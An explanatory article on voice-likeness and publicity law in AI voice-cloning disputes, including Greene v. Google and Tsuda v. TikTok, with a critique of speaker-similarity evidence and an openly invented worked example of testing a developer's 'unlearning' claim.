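Copyright protects recordings of a singer but not her voice. If a company imitates her in an advertisement without using her recordings, she usually relies on the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial use of their identity, including their name, image and often voice. In the United States, this right comes mostly from state law and varies by state. Broadly, a court asks whether people would identify her from what the company used, and whether the company used her identity for gain.

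### Human sound-alikes

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her songs in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency licensed the song, hired her former backing singer Ula Hedwig, and told Hedwig to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The commercial did not use Midler's name or picture. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that a company commits a wrong under California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The evidence that the voice sounded like Midler's was informal. People had told her that the commercial sounded exactly like her, and a manager with no connection to her swore that he had thought she was singing.

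*Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) applied the same rule to the gravel-voiced singer Tom Waits, who refuses to appear in advertisements. Frito-Lay's agency hired a musician who had performed Waits's songs for years and had him sing about Doritos. The judge told jurors that anyone may imitate a singer's style, and that Waits could win only if the imitation was good enough that people who knew his voice believed he was singing. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation for the imitation, plus $2 million in punitive damages.

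Neither company copied a recording of the singer for its commercial, and proving that would not have been a defence. Similarly, proof that a developer deleted a singer's recordings supports the claim that her data no longer influence the model, but she can still sue if somebody deliberately uses output that passes for her to sell something.

Deletion may help a developer on the question of intent. A developer that removed a person's recordings and blocked her name can argue that it was trying to avoid imitating her. That argument is not available to a customer who tries 40 synthetic voices and picks one for a commercial because it sounds like her.

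### David Greene and the NotebookLM host

David Greene hosted the NPR programme *Morning Edition* for most of the 2010s, when it had about 13 million listeners. In autumn 2024, a former colleague emailed to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. Google's NotebookLM turns documents into podcasts with two AI hosts, and the colleague thought the male host sounded very much like Greene. Greene sued Google in a California state court for violating his right of publicity under both statute and common law (judge-made law), and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment (Greene, 2026, *Complaint*).

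Mike Pesca, a podcaster who once worked with Greene and tries to identify the actors in commercials as a hobby, told reporters that he thought of Greene immediately. A writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, described the voice as "eerily like" Greene's. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* reports that other people online named the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*. The complaint also cites a travel-technology site as an example of reviewers comparing the host to Greene, although the passage it quotes mentions only the flow and cadence of a "typical NPR explainer", which many presenters share.

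These reactions show that some people hear Greene in the voice, but not how many, because people who didn't recognise him had no reason to write to him. A survey could estimate the proportion. Researchers would play the clip to public-radio listeners who had not heard of the lawsuit and ask whether the voice reminded them of anyone, without suggesting names. Other listeners would hear a different synthetic podcast host as a control. If 22% named Greene for Google's voice and 3% named him for the control (invented figures), about 19% would have named him because of the voice itself and not just the format.

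Google says it based the male voice on a paid professional actor. Greene argues that his voice and mannerisms could not appear in the podcasts unless they had been in the training data. That doesn't follow, because an actor who sounds like him could produce the same result. The complaint also alleges that Google deliberately made the voice similar enough to deceive ordinary listeners, "regardless of the precise technical means used".

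The second argument became important when Google moved the case to federal court. Google argued that Greene was really objecting to the copying of his recordings, which would make this a copyright dispute. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent the case back to state court in July 2026. His *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) concludes that the claims concern NotebookLM's outputs, and that any copying was only a means of producing them. Google had also argued that *Midler* was different because a human had imitated the voice, but Breyer read that decision as covering voice imitation in general.

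He distinguished it from cases in which the defendant had reused a recording, such as a sample of a song. When the whole complaint is about a recorded performance, federal copyright law displaces the state claim. But a recording captures only part of a voice, because the speaker can always say something new.

Breyer's ruling settled which court should hear the case. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, its argument that Greene would have no case even if everything he alleged were true. Google now has to answer the claims, but the ruling does not establish that the voice is Greene's or that Google trained on it.

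Cornell's James Grimmelmann told reporters that Greene does not necessarily have to prove that the model was trained on his voice, or that the two voices are identical. He would have to show that enough listeners assume the voice is his to affect his reputation or his ability to earn money from his voice. Adam Eisgrau of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress thinks Greene may lose if jurors hear only the tone and delivery of a typical presenter, learned from many people.

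If Google proves that its actor was the source of the voice, it may have a good defense to Greene's statutory claim but a weaker one to his common-law claim. The Ninth Circuit rejected Midler's claim under California's publicity statute because the statute covered the use of a person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, but Midler won under common law.

Whether the voice comes from the actor also affects what Greene could gain by winning. Among other things, he wants the court to order Google to delete data acquired from or related to him and to stop offering products that rely on those data. If the voice is the actor's, Google could comply in full without changing how the AI host sounds.

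### What the score of 53 to 60 measures

Greene hired an unnamed voice-recognition company. It compared recordings of him with the NotebookLM host's voice using four speaker-recognition networks, which gave cosine similarities of 0.61, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.53. The company multiplied these by 100 and reported, on a scale from −100% to 100%, "a confidence of 53-60%" that Google had used his voice for training. The Philadelphia Inquirer repeated the percentages but explained that any score above zero counts as similar.

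These figures are not probabilities, because their scale goes down to −100%. Converting the same similarities to the usual percentage scale of 0 to 100 gives about 77 to 81, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

According to the complaint, the company treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. In the poorly scanned email attached to the complaint, the figure looks more like 30%. The difference affects how to read the company's control test, which compared the NotebookLM voice with other NPR hosts. The host A Martínez scored 0.28 on one recording and 0.35 on another. With a 30% threshold, the second recording would count as a "relatively high" match, even though nobody accuses Google of copying his voice.

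The other three male hosts in the control test scored below 0.2. So the NotebookLM voice is clearly closer to Greene than to these four colleagues, which makes it less likely that the networks were responding only to a public-radio sound. But four men are far too few to show how rare such a score is, and the company did not choose them for sounding like Greene. The laboratory that compared OpenAI's Sky with Scarlett Johansson used about 600 actresses. (The women in Greene's control test say nothing about him, because the company compared them with NotebookLM's female host.)

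To weigh the score, an examiner would need to know how high genuine recordings of Greene with similar sound quality score against each other on each network. If they typically reach 0.85, then 0.60 suggests a similar voice and not a copy. If recordings from his different programmes score only 0.62, the NotebookLM host is about as close to Greene as those recordings are to each other. The examiner would also need scores for a large group of American men with warm, conversational voices, and could then use both sets of figures to calculate a likelihood ratio.

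The ordinary speech of Google's actor can also be compared with both voices. If it scores 0.80 against the NotebookLM voice and 0.60 against Greene's (again invented), the simplest explanation is that Google hired a man who sounds like Greene. If it scores only 0.20 against the product he supposedly voiced, Google would need to explain the mismatch.

The four networks' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all compared the same few voices and a misleading feature could raise every score. One of the networks was TitaNet. In a study by Tang and Groh, its ranking of which speakers sound alike matched listeners' rankings only loosely, so a high TitaNet score doesn't guarantee that the public will recognize the voice as Greene's.

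The company's chief executive expressed a "confident opinion" that Google had trained on Greene's voice, but the scores don't support a claim that strong. Testing it would require a model trained without his recordings, and the company had only the finished product.

### Kenjiro Tsuda and the friend's voice

Kenjiro Tsuda is a Japanese actor with a deep voice, known for playing Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. An anonymous TikTok account called "Nanami" used a voice very similar to his to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and similar subjects. The account earned roughly $3,000 to $4,700 a month, according to *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (Amber V, 2026). Tsuda sued TikTok in November 2025 to have the videos removed.

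TikTok's side called the narration a "generic male voice" and pointed to the uploader's explanation on another website that the AI had trained on a friend's voice. Even if both statements were true, the voice could still remind people of Tsuda, since the friend may sound like him. Yamaguchi reported in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* that viewers of the videos often remarked on the similarity.

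These comments are better evidence than the emails Greene received, because they came from the videos' audience. But the account's name had already suggested a character Tsuda plays, so the comments don't show how many people would have recognised him from the voice alone.

On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court dismissed Tsuda's suit without issuing an order against TikTok, because the account and its videos were already gone. Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi nevertheless stated that a human voice is "symbolic of individual personality", like a portrait. She said that using a voice without permission infringes publicity rights when the user obviously intends to exploit its commercial appeal. Yamaguchi describes this as the first time a Japanese court has acknowledged a right to one's voice.

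*Your voice is not a genre*, in the entertainment and licensing newsletter The Tokyo Ticker (2026), reports that the court stated the general rule without deciding whether anyone had infringed Tsuda's rights, though some coverage gives the impression that he proved infringement. Without a decision on infringement, the ruling leaves open how similar a voice must be and how a court should measure similarity. Under Takahashi's rule, the uploader might still be liable even with proof that the AI had trained on a friend's voice. A court could look at the account's name, the choice of voice and the income to decide whether the uploader wanted to profit from Tsuda's appeal.

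Japan has no statute that grants rights in a voice. Judges developed its publicity rights, which the Supreme Court recognised for names and portraits in 2012. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry is considering whether to mention voices explicitly in the law against unfair competition. According to a guide by the Japan Actors' Union, a character's name alone can point to a particular actor, as "Nanami" did here. To find out whether people will recognise Tsuda, a tester therefore needs to try his characters' names as prompts and show listeners any title or caption that the product's users would see.

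### Actors the public cannot name

*Midler* and *Waits* protect only widely known voices, so they are little use to most voice actors. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings on the freelance marketplace Fiverr to buyers who turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. Lovo then offered clones of their voices under invented names. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in New York dismissed the copyright claims over the clones' speech. *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the ruling that copyright does not cover "this kind of imperfect mimicry", however advanced the technology.

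The judge allowed claims to go ahead under New York's Civil Rights Law, which bars companies from using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, even if the person is not famous. Lehrman and Sage also had better evidence of origin than Greene, because they could trace the recordings to particular sales. In a case like theirs, where the data came from can matter more than whether strangers recognise the voice.

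China's first judgment on an AI voice also concerned a voice artist, surnamed Yin, who had recorded audiobooks. The company that owned the recordings supplied them to a software firm, which used them to make a text-to-speech voice. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that owning the copyright in the recordings did not give the owner permission to clone her voice. It awarded her 250,000 yuan, then about $35,000.

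The Beijing court asked whether the public, or people in the relevant field, could connect the synthetic voice with Yin through its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. After comparing the voices in court, the judges found them highly consistent. If few listeners know a person's name but audiobook producers know their voice, a removal test should recruit listeners from that field rather than from the general public.

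### "Readily identifiable"

Newer laws and bills often cover a voice or likeness that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person's. Their other requirements differ, and so does what a listener would have to report:

| Rule | Resemblance required |
|---|---|
| California common law, *Midler* and *Waits* | Deliberate imitation of a distinctive, widely known voice for commercial gain; in *Waits*, people who knew the voice had to believe he was performing |
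| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | A sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the real voice or a simulation |
| NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in Congress (2025 version) | A computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as the person's voice or visual likeness |
| New York's statute on dead performers, as passed in 2020 | A digital performance so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe the person gave it |
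| Beijing Internet Court (2024) | The public, or people in the relevant field, can connect the voice with the person |

Listeners can recognize a voice without believing that its owner spoke. They may hear a metallic clone of the singer and know at once whom it imitates and that she never recorded it. The clip could be readily identifiable but would fail the test in *Waits*, and the NO FAKES bill might not cover it either if the metallic sound made it unrealistic.

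A tester can ask listeners whom a clip sounds like and, separately, whether they think that person recorded it. Suppose 70 of 100 listeners name a particular singer, but only 30 think she recorded the clip. The first number is evidence of whether she is identifiable, and the second of whether the imitation would deceive people. Asking only "Is this the singer?" confuses the two, because a listener who recognises whose voice is being imitated may truthfully answer no.

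None of these rules sets a percentage of listeners who must recognise the person. The phrase "attributable to a particular individual" suggests that a tester should record every name listeners give. If 20% name Greene and 18% name Laporte, it is doubtful that the voice is readily identifiable as either. If 20% name Greene and no other name exceeds 1%, the case for Greene is stronger.

The ELVIS Act allows claims against people who publish imitations and against anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. A model fine-tuned on one singer and posted under her name fits that description far better than a general speech generator that can also imitate her.

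### Suno and the model trained on licensed music

A group of musicians is suing Suno, whose app generates songs from text prompts, in federal court in Massachusetts. In a proposed class action under the publicity laws of more than a dozen states, they allege that users can type in an artist's name and get songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke the artist. According to The Tokyo Ticker, Suno replies that users write the prompts, that its system replaces artists' names with genre descriptions, that its training data have no field for artists' names, and that nobody owns a style.

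On November 24, 2026, the musicians amended their complaint, adding 16 more acts, including The Chicks. The next day, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint". The denial was procedural, since the motion addressed the earlier complaint. The judge has not decided whether the musicians' claims are sound, and Suno can make its arguments again.

The amended complaint also targets a newer model, v6. Suno says it trained v6 only on licensed music, but the musicians say the model still imitates artists whom users name. This is close to the situation of a developer who removes an artist's data and then faces a complaint that the model still imitates the artist. However, licensed music may include the artists' own recordings if their record companies agreed to license them, so v6 was not necessarily trained without those recordings.

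An imitation of a plaintiff would be unsurprising if v6 trained on her songs. Otherwise, it would suggest that the model had learned her style from similar singers or from other people's versions of her songs. This difference matters for a copyright claim over training. For the publicity claim, the musicians can argue in either case that Suno profits when listeners recognise them.

To check Suno's account of how it handles names, a tester could generate 100 songs from prompts that name the artist, 100 from the genre description that Suno substitutes, and 100 from prompts that name a different singer in the same genre. Fans would then say whom each song sounds like. If they named the artist for 40 songs in the first group, 12 in the second and 10 in the third, her name would be affecting the songs beyond setting their genre, and Suno's account would be incomplete.

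If fans name her for 40 songs in each of the first two groups, the substitution works as Suno describes, but the description still leads the model to imitate her. The tester would have to read the description to see how specific it is, because "Country ballad with acoustic guitar" could fit thousands of singers, while a sentence about a husky alto, close sibling harmonies and a banjo might fit only one band.

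### Proof that a removal test can supply

A plaintiff may use several kinds of proof, and a removal test is better suited to some than to others:

| Kind of proof | What it bears on | Can a removal test supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition by listeners or viewers | Whether people identify the person | Yes, if the judges resemble the real audience and the test includes sound-alikes or look-alikes |
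| Expert acoustics or facial comparison | How unusual the resemblance is | Yes, if the tester has suitable comparison samples |
| The defendant's intent | Whether somebody set out to exploit the person's identity | No; requests for a licence, casting notes, prompts and emails are better evidence |
| Training records | Whether the person's data went into the model | No; a retrained reference can show only whether those data affect the resemblance |

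Even the first two kinds need some adjustment for court. A removal test may show that listeners recognise the singer in 8 of 100 outputs, which helps predict what a model will do. A publicity claim, however, usually concerns particular outputs used commercially. If an advertiser generates 100 clips and broadcasts the one that sounds most like her, the 92 in which listeners wouldn't recognise her are no defence. By contrast, millions of podcasts have used essentially one voice for NotebookLM's male host, so the number of clips matters less than whether listeners recognise that voice.

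The tester also has to use the version that the public encountered, because a developer may have changed the voice since a lawsuit began. This means keeping dated samples of the NotebookLM host for Greene, and saving the videos, account name and viewers' comments for Tsuda before the account disappears.

The results may also become evidence about intent, though the test wasn't designed to measure it. Suppose a developer deletes the singer's recordings and then finds that her fans still mistake 40 of 100 clips for her, compared with 5 of 100 clips of other women of her age and accent. If the developer releases the voice anyway and advertises it with the kind of song she is best known for, her lawyers will ask for the test report. The report would not prove that the developer meant to copy her, but the developer could no longer plausibly claim to be surprised by the resemblance.

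## A worked test from claim to report

A voice actor who narrates audiobooks discovers that a speech generator will read any text in her voice if users type her name. She asks the developer to remove her. Two months later the developer replies that it has "unlearned" her, and her agent hires a tester to check. The actor, the developer and all the figures are invented, apart from results credited to a published source. In similar real disputes, several narrators have joined other plaintiffs in suing Google and Meta, accusing the companies of using their voices to build AI or other voice products. Both companies want the cases dismissed, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

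### Setting up the test

The tester first asks what "unlearned" means. The developer makes all three possible claims: her recordings no longer influence the model, the model can no longer imitate her, and users will not hear imitations of her. The developer found 31 hours of her audiobooks in the training data and used them to train the finished model to answer requests for her voice with other voices. The product accepts written prompts and short clips of a voice to copy, and has no filter. The developer keeps the parameters private, so the tester skips the recovery test and notes this in the report.

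As a demonstration, the developer offers to apply the same edit to a volunteer who was never in the training data. The tester declines, because that would be an easier test. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that their best method separated removed speakers from others slightly better when the removed speakers were new to the model (an AUC of 0.99 against 0.95 with one speaker removed, and 0.81 against 0.77 with fifteen).

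The developer agrees to train one reference model from scratch without her recordings. A search of the training data for her voice finds four more hours, from adverts and a museum guide that do not credit her, and the developer leaves these out too.

For scoring, the tester picks a speaker-recognition network that was not used in the edit. The genuine recordings of the actor date from the same years as the audiobooks because voices change with age, health and training, as Yang and colleagues describe. A model that learned her voice at 35 will imitate how she sounded at 35. The tester compares these recordings with recordings of 2,000 other women and sets the threshold at the score that 20 of the women reach, which gives a false match rate of 1%.

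The report should give those counts as well as the percentage. Two matches among 200 women would also be 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%, compared with about 0.6% to 1.5% for 20 among 2,000. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) shows how such counts affect the weight of an expert's opinion. In its example, someone who has seen no test results for an examiner gives a reported identification a likelihood ratio of only 4. Test results can change that ratio by an amount that depends on the number of tests.

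Finally, the tester writes 300 prompts before hearing any output. All of them ask for a woman's voice that is low and dry, with the actor's age and accent, and half also give her name. Each model produces one output per prompt, with the same generation settings, because the settings can affect the result considerably. One setting controls how strongly the inputs steer the output. When Kim and colleagues lowered it from 0.7 to 0, their edited model's similarity to the removed speakers rose from 0.169 to 0.265.

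### Matches without a clip

The tester runs the 300 prompts without a clip, then generates another 300 outputs per model from a three-second clip of the actor, with no name or description.

| Model | Matches without a clip | Matches with a clip |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 246 (82%) | 192 (64%) |
| Edited | 27 (9%) | 183 (61%) |
| Retrained reference | 18 (6%) | 174 (58%) |

Without a clip, the edit eliminated most of the imitations. The edited model still matches her 3 percentage points more often than the reference does. The standard error of that difference is

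$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{300} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{300}} \approx 0.0215,$$

and the 95% interval is 0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.0215, or about −1 to 7 percentage points.

The interval includes zero, so the test provides no clear sign that the edited model imitates her more often than the reference. It also does not show that the two are equal, because a gap of 7 points would fit the data too. If the true gap is 3 points, the tester would need about 1,200 outputs per model for an 80% chance of detecting it. The interval accounts only for randomness in generating outputs. Another reference, trained with a different random seed, might have produced 10 matches or 25.

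### Why the reference matches more often than strangers do

Only 1% of the 2,000 women match the actor, so chance alone would produce about 3 matches in 300 outputs. The reference model produced 18, far too many for chance, although it never trained on her known recordings.

The search may have missed some recordings of her, but a simpler explanation is that the prompts describe her kind of voice. The 2,000 women's voices vary widely, while the reference's outputs are nearly all low, dry voices with her accent. To check this, the tester scores genuine recordings of 400 women who fit the prompts' description, and 20 of them (5%) match. The reference's 6% is therefore about what one would expect from women who happen to sound like her.

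Different people can also have similar voices. Barrington and colleagues paired each of their 220 speakers with the most similar other speaker, and the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 on the network TitaNet. David Greene's scores against Google's podcast host were no higher than about 0.6.

A realistic target for the edited model on these prompts is therefore about 5% or 6%. To reach 1%, the developer would have to stop the model from producing many voices that belong to other women or to nobody in particular.

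### Matches with a clip

Given a three-second clip of her speech, the edited model matches her in 61% of outputs, and the reference does so in 58%. The difference is again 3 points, with an interval of about −5 to 11. Even the original model reaches only 64%, since it gets the clip but not her name. Neither the edit nor complete deletion makes much difference here, because the clip supplies the voice. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real speech generator, which copied people outside its training data about as well as people in it.

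The developer's edit covered only requests by name or description. It could also have trained the model to use other voices when given clips of the removed speakers, as Kim and colleagues did.

### The listening panel

The tester recruits 120 people who have listened to several of the actor's audiobooks, because familiar listeners are harder to fool. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) surveyed 200 people, who told synthetic speech from the real speaker about 50% of the time when they did not know the voice and nearly 80% when they did.

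Forty of the listeners hear the edited model's ten closest matches to the actor's voice, chosen from the 300 outputs it generated without a clip. Another forty hear the reference's ten closest matches, and the last forty hear synthetic clips of a different woman with the same accent. Nobody tells the listeners who the test is about. They say who the voice reminds them of, if anyone, and whether they think that person made the recording.

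| Clips | Listeners who name the actor |
|---|---|
| Edited model's closest | 12 of 40 |
| Reference's closest | 9 of 40 |
| Another woman's synthetic voice | 2 of 40 |

The 12 listeners are 30% of their group, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. The gap between 12 and 2 is unlikely to be chance, so the edited model's closest outputs remind some people of the actor. But the gap between 12 and 9 could easily be chance, so the panel's result is not good evidence that her recordings caused the resemblance. Only 4 of the 12 believe she made the recording. The 30% does not apply to ordinary outputs, because the tester picked the closest ten.

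### The three claims

The data claim is unsupported. The edited model started from parameters trained on her recordings, and the developer used those recordings again for the edit. Similar match rates for the edited model and the reference do not show that the recordings no longer influence the parameters, and the developer has no certificate showing this.

The claim that the model can no longer imitate her is false, because it succeeds in 61% of attempts when given a three-second clip. It would be fair to make the narrower claim that, without a clip, the edited model matches her far less often than before, and at most about 7 percentage points more often than the reference.

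The output claim is false too. The product accepts clips and has no filter, so users hear the same imitations as the tester.

Releasing the reference instead of the edited model would make the data claim true, provided the search had found all her recordings. The other two claims would still be false, since the reference copies her from a clip almost as often.

### Four readings of the same results

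A machine-learning researcher, a forensic examiner and two kinds of court would each use these results to answer a different question.

| | Machine-learning paper | Forensic report | Copyright court | Publicity court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the edited model behave as if it had never trained on her? | How strongly do the findings support one explanation over another? | Did someone copy protected expression from a particular work? | Do people identify her, and did someone exploit her identity? |
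| Comparison | Edited model with original and retrained reference | Her recordings with those of women who could be mistaken for her | An output with a particular recording or text | The published clip, in context, with her voice |
| Threshold | A similarity cutoff and a margin around the reference | None; a likelihood ratio | Substantial similarity, with no set number | Often "readily identifiable", with no set percentage |
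| Judge | A recognition network, sometimes with listeners | The examiner weighs the findings; the court decides | A judge, then usually a jury | A judge or jury, helped by evidence from listeners |
| Error it guards against | Blaming her data for a likeness learned from others | Treating a common resemblance as rare | Giving someone control over what copyright leaves free | Letting a company profit from her identity by using a sound-alike |

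A machine-learning paper would probably report a success. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, describes speaker unlearning as effective if similarity falls for the removed speakers and stays high for the others. Here, matches fell from 82% to 9%. Suppose that for 20 other narrators they fell only from 80% to 78%. A paper that tested only written prompts would miss the 61% match rate when the prompt includes a clip.

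A forensic examiner would want to know which explanations to compare. If the question is whether a model was trained on her recordings, a matching output from the original model has a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.06, or about 14, against the reference. For the edited model, the ratio is 0.09/0.06, or 1.5, without a clip and 0.61/0.58, or 1.05, with one. A match from the edited model is therefore very weak evidence that it was trained on her recordings, although the developer's account confirms that it was. NIST slides on the European guideline for forensic reports advise examiners to assess the value of the findings and not give an opinion on the competing explanations. No rule in US federal courts prescribes a method for comparing voices, according to Yang and colleagues, but whoever offers the evidence must show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods.

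The match rates would be of little use to a court hearing a copyright claim, because the outputs are new texts spoken in a voice like hers, and copyright does not protect a voice. Whether the developer could lawfully copy 35 hours of recordings for training is a separate question, and her publishers may own the rights to many of those recordings.

In a publicity case the listener panel matters most, especially if a company has used one of the ten closest clips in an advertisement. Nine listeners named her from the reference model's outputs. A machine-learning researcher would take that as a sign that the edit left little of her in the model, while her lawyer would use it to show that a model can evoke her even without her recordings. She would still have to prove that the company exploited the resemblance and, in some courts, that it did so deliberately.

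### What the tester should report

| Item | Entry in this case |
|---|---|
| Data removed | 35 hours left out of the reference, found by name and by voice; nothing removed from the edited model's original training, and the edit reused her recordings |
| Elicitation used | 300 prompts without a clip, half with her name; 300 outputs from a three-second clip; all generation settings; no recovery test |
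| Raw scores | The similarity score of each of the 1,800 outputs, the name of the network and the threshold |
| Reference | One model, trained from scratch with one random seed |
| Population | 2,000 women of all kinds (20 match) and 400 who fit the prompts (20 match) |
| Panel | Three groups of 40 familiar listeners, how the tester chose the clips, the questions, and every name that listeners gave |
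| Uncertainty | −1 to 7 points without a clip and −5 to 11 with one; variation between training runs unknown |

With the raw scores, a reader can apply a stricter threshold or look for a few very close imitations that the match rate doesn't show. The scores are hard to interpret without the name of the network that produced them.

### Results that would change the verdicts

No number of matches could establish the data claim. The developer would have to provide a certificate with a tight limit for the edited model, or release a retrained model with records showing what it was trained on.

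The finding that the edited model is close to the reference depends on a few matches. With 32 matches instead of 27, the interval would no longer include zero, and the tester would report signs that the model had kept something of her. The total could also miss a difference from the reference on one type of prompt. Here, 13 of the 27 matches came from prompts with her name and 14 from prompts without it. If 24 had instead come from the 150 prompts without her name, compared with 9 for the reference, the difference on those prompts would be 10 points, with an interval of 3 to 17. That would suggest that the edit had mainly broken the link to her name.

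The ability claim would become plausible if matches with a clip fell from 61% to about 5%, the rate for women who sound like her. The tester would then need to try longer clips and other settings, and run a recovery test if the claim covers further training. For the output claim, the developer could add a filter that blocks clips of her, and the tester would repeat both sets of prompts on the finished product. Even with no matches in 300 attempts, the true rate for such attempts could be as high as 1%.

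The forensic reading would change if only 1% of the 400 similar women had matched, because similar voices would no longer explain the reference's 6%. The tester would then have to search the reference's training data again for recordings of the actor. The copyright reading would change if an output reproduced part of one of her audiobooks instead of reading a new text. Her publicity claim would be much weaker if 12 listeners had also named her when they heard the other woman's synthetic voice, because they might name her for any low, dry voice with that accent.
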